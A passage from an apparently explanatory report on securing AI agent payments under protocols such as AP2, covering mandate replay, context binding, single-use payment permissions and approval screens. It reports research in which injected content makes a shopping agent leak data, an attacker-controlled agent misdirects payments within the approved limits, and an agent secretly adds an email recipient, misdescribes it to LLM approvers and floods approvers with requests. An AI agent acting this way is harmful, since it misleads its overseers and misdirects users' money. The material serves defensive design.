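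Aviv and colleagues also cite earlier work on the weaknesses that AP2 inherits. Louck and colleagues examined the security of Agent2Agent, a protocol that carries messages between agents in many AP2 systems. Debi and colleagues showed that malicious content could change how a shopping agent ranked products and make it leak user data, even when the mandates were properly signed.

A mandate with a valid signature may also be used more than once, which is known as replay. This can happen without an attacker if an agent receives no reply, tries again and pays the supplier twice. In a failure of context binding, a merchant or payment service accepts a validly signed mandate that the user issued for a different task or merchant.

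Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, simulated both problems at eBay. Their basic verifier checked only the signature and expiry date, and stopped none of the attacks. Their improved version also accepted each mandate only once, and only for the task, agent, merchant and type of action it belonged to. It stopped every attack without rejecting legitimate requests, and took about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions per second.

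These success rates mostly follow from the design, since the basic verifier lacked the checks that could have stopped the attacks. The more useful finding is that a verifier needs both added checks, one to prevent a mandate from being used twice and the other to prevent payment to the wrong merchant.

Lan and colleagues studied version 0.1 of AP2, and version 0.2 has since added defences against replay. For example, the shopping agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. Because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, a firm should enforce this rule in ordinary code rather than rely on the agent to follow it.

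Software tests in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) support the idea that AP2 protects what it signs. The reference code for version 0.2 rejected attempts to redirect payments or exceed a mandate's terms. But a total budget is enforced only if the firm's own software records earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments of €30,000 would both pass under a budget of €48,000.

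Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed the security of AI agents that buy and pay on their own, and of the protocols these agents use, including AP2. They drew on 142 sources, including research papers, protocol documents, regulations and industry reports, to identify 12 ways in which a failure in one part of a system, such as the agent's reasoning, can cause harm in another, such as the payment. They marked those with little direct evidence as more speculative. In early 2026 they described AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation, so there was little real use from which to estimate how often it fails.

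### When several versions of a payment are valid

An approval can be genuine but out of date. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) study an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment, and at most one correction. Later, the firm decides that the 12 units should go to the alternative recipient. The payments fall due before the payment service can verify this decision, and an attacker controls the agent.

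The firm could cap the total amount of corrected payments, but the cap would have to be at least 12 units to allow correction of the largest payment. The agent could then send the largest payment to the outdated recipient and all three smaller payments to alternative recipients. The three corrections total 12 units, so they stay within the cap, but all 24 units go to the wrong recipients.

The other control allows only one correction. The agent can still misdirect the 12 units and one payment of 4, but it has to send the other two payments to the right recipients.

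| Payment | Correct recipient | Worst case with a cap of 12 units | Worst case with one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | Alternative | Original (wrong) | Original (wrong) |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Alternative (wrong) |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| Total misdirected | | 24 units | 16 units |

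No control can reduce the 16 units without timely evidence of the current plan. The four payments in the last column match another plan that the payer approved, in which only the first 4-unit payment changes. If the firm had chosen that plan, the service would have had to make these payments. The service receives the same requests and valid approvals in both cases, so any rule that blocks the attack would also block a legitimate batch. A purchasing agent has the same problem when different requests from two managers reach it as identical handoffs.

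The firm can avoid the loss by proving which plan is current, revoking the old approval in time or delaying the payments. A signed statement of the plan is enough only if the service requires it and can verify that it is the latest. Delaying part of the batch can also limit the loss. If the 12-unit payment could wait for confirmation, the other payments could send at most 8 units to the wrong recipients.

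Limiting the number of corrections reduces the worst-case loss by a third in this example. Zheng and colleagues prove that this is the largest possible reduction when the payer allows corrections to a quarter of the payments and the amounts stay the same. If all payments are equal, or the payer allows corrections to at least half of them, the two controls give the same result.

The gains in their tests were smaller. In batches of 16 to 64 payments, with corrections allowed for a quarter of the payments, the worst-case loss fell by 16.2–16.9% with one set of simulated amounts and by 10.1–12.5% with another. When they kept the original payment sequences from the second set and allowed one correction, the loss fell by 2.7%. With one correction allowed per batch in the first set, it fell by 2.6% for batches of 32 payments and by 1.3% for batches of 64.

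Zheng and colleagues call the study exploratory because they added more batch sizes and limits after early tests showed small gains. They constructed the recipients and corrections themselves and did not test the method with AP2. A firm that manually sets a limit on the number of corrections would get the same protection.

Outdated payments also occur without AI agents. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit which found that the City University of New York made a duplicate payment of $544. Someone had cashed the original cheque before the university stopped it, and the university never recovered the money.

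### Tying an approval to one payment

Banks exchange many payments as ISO 20022 messages. This international standard puts the amount, currency, payer, payee and other details in separate fields, so software can read and check a message more easily. But a message to pay the right supplier €57,600 would be just as valid as one for €48,000. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) points out that messaging standards alone neither ensure that an approval can be used only once nor stop a second valid message that differs in one important field.

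Kodathala and colleagues explain that, for remote payments, a European rule requires the code that authenticates the payer to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. If an agent changed the payment from €48,000 to €57,600 after the payer had approved it, the code would no longer work.

The rule does not help if the payer sees €57,600 and approves it. The payer may be an accountant who has never read the manager's request. The rule also covers only the amount and the payee, so the approval screen could comply without mentioning the quantity or the unfinished security review.

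Das proposes a single-use permission for every payment. An agent's payment instruction has no effect until it receives this permission. Software calculates a hash from the amount, currency, payee, purpose and other important fields. A protected control system then checks the instruction against the firm's rules, stores evidence of the check and issues a permission for that payment only.

Just before the money moves, the bank or payment service calculates the hash again from the live instruction. If the two hashes match and the permission is still valid, the service makes the payment and, in the same step, marks the permission as used. In one example, a permission to pay a supplier €150 lasts ten seconds. A permission for €48,000 could not be used to release €57,600, pay a different account or pay the same invoice twice.

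Das notes that an agent with permission to pay approved vendors can still choose the wrong vendor or invoice total. As with authority attenuation, the control system needs a limit specific enough to prevent the laptop overpayment.

The proposal is a single-author Internet-Draft from August 2026, not an adopted standard. The author can replace it at any time, and it expires on February 28, 2027. Das suggests that a bank start with one payment route and measure mismatches, attempts at reuse and delays.

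A signature also does not prove that the signer had the right to spend the firm's money. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central record of who may act for an organization, for what purpose, up to what amount, for how long and with whose additional approval. Software would check this record at each payment, because a manager's authority may have changed since the approval. It would also reserve part of the budget before each payment, so that two simultaneous payments could not use the same money.

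Under this proposal, an agent could act alone within its limits, but a person would have to approve a new payee, a changed account or a higher amount. The laptop manager's one-off condition about the security review would still have to be added to the record from the request. Blackburn and colleagues are executives at ChainIT, which developed the system, and their white paper describes its architecture but does not report an independent test.

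### What a human approver sees

Many firms rely on a person to approve important actions. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in production used some form of approval while the agent was running. The share is much lower among the published n8n workflows, which may be because they are templates rather than production systems.

Approval helps only if the approval screen shows what the system will do. If the agent writes the description, it can mislead the approver, whether by mistake or on purpose. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. In the test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the action when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card that software had generated from the actual email.

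Across all the tests, the software-generated card raised the share of attacks that the language models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. Kodathala and colleagues used only language models and simulated approvers, so these figures are not evidence about people. An accountant might overlook the second recipient on the accurate card or notice something odd about the agent's description.

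Even an accurate approval screen does not help if the action can change after approval. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this for eight approval mechanisms in software for building agents. Three always carried out the approved action, and one did so unless someone could alter its stored data. The other four let someone change the action after approval. A firm can prevent this by storing the approved payment where the agent cannot access it and executing only that stored version.

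A smaller weakness is that AP2's sample approval screen shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the software checks the merchant's identification number. Two different payees could therefore look the same to the user. For a bank transfer, the screen should show the account number and whether it matches the supplier's record.

An approver also needs the original request to judge whether a correctly displayed payment is the right one. The table shows what an approver could notice about three errors in the laptop purchase.

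| What the approver sees | €9,600 overpayment | Order before the security review | Changed bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments and batch total | Hardly noticeable | Not visible | Not visible |
| The agent's description | Visible only if the description gives the amount correctly | Visible only if the agent mentions it | Visible only if the agent mentions it |
| The exact payment | Visible only to someone who knows the budget | Not visible | Visible only to someone who knows the account on file |
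| The exact payment, the request, the review record and the account on file | Visible | Visible | Visible |

A second approver adds little if both people see the same incomplete screen. If it omits the budget, for example, both will miss an overpayment. Blackburn and colleagues mention a related problem in which two people approve a payment on a screen that does not match the file the firm later sends to the bank.

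Approval also has to come before the order goes out, because a firm that rejects the invoice after delivery may still owe the money.

### Approving payments in batches

The Coupa agent's batches contained an average of 171 payments, and a person or another system had to release each batch. An approver may notice an unusual total, an unfamiliar payee or a duplicate invoice, but a payment that differs from the original request is harder to find. If the payments average €8,400, a batch totals about €1.44 million, and the €9,600 overpayment adds only 0.7%.

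Opening a few payments at random rarely helps the approver find an error. If one of the 171 payments in a batch is wrong, an approver who opens ten has a 5.8% chance of opening that one. Opening all of them at one minute each would take almost three hours.

Most batches would also contain no errors. In the earlier cost estimate, 20 altered payments out of 50,000 got past the software checks. With 171 payments per batch, about one batch in 15 would contain one. An approver who released every batch unread would be right more than 90% of the time, so a low rate of complaints is weak evidence that approvers check carefully.

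Sending a person too many approval requests can also lead them to approve a harmful one. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on the number of requests in any of the seven mechanisms they could test for one. Even with their own secure approval system, an agent that sent many requests got a harmful one approved in 45–60% of attempts. This result depends on how they modelled a tired or inattentive person, but it suggests that a firm should limit the number of requests and combine duplicates.

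A firm could let software compare every payment with the request and send only the differences to a person. For the laptops, the approver's screen could show "Limit €48,000 including VAT, payment €57,600 including VAT". The approver should also review the largest payments and a random sample of the rest, because the software cannot check a requirement that is missing from its rules.

A firm could estimate the share of errors its approvers catch by adding known errors to test batches that cannot move money. The errors should include wrong tax bases, missing approvals and changed accounts, and the approvers should have their usual amount of time. If they found 35 of 50 errors, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The firm should also count the correct payments approvers reject, since an approver who rejected everything would find all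 50 errors.
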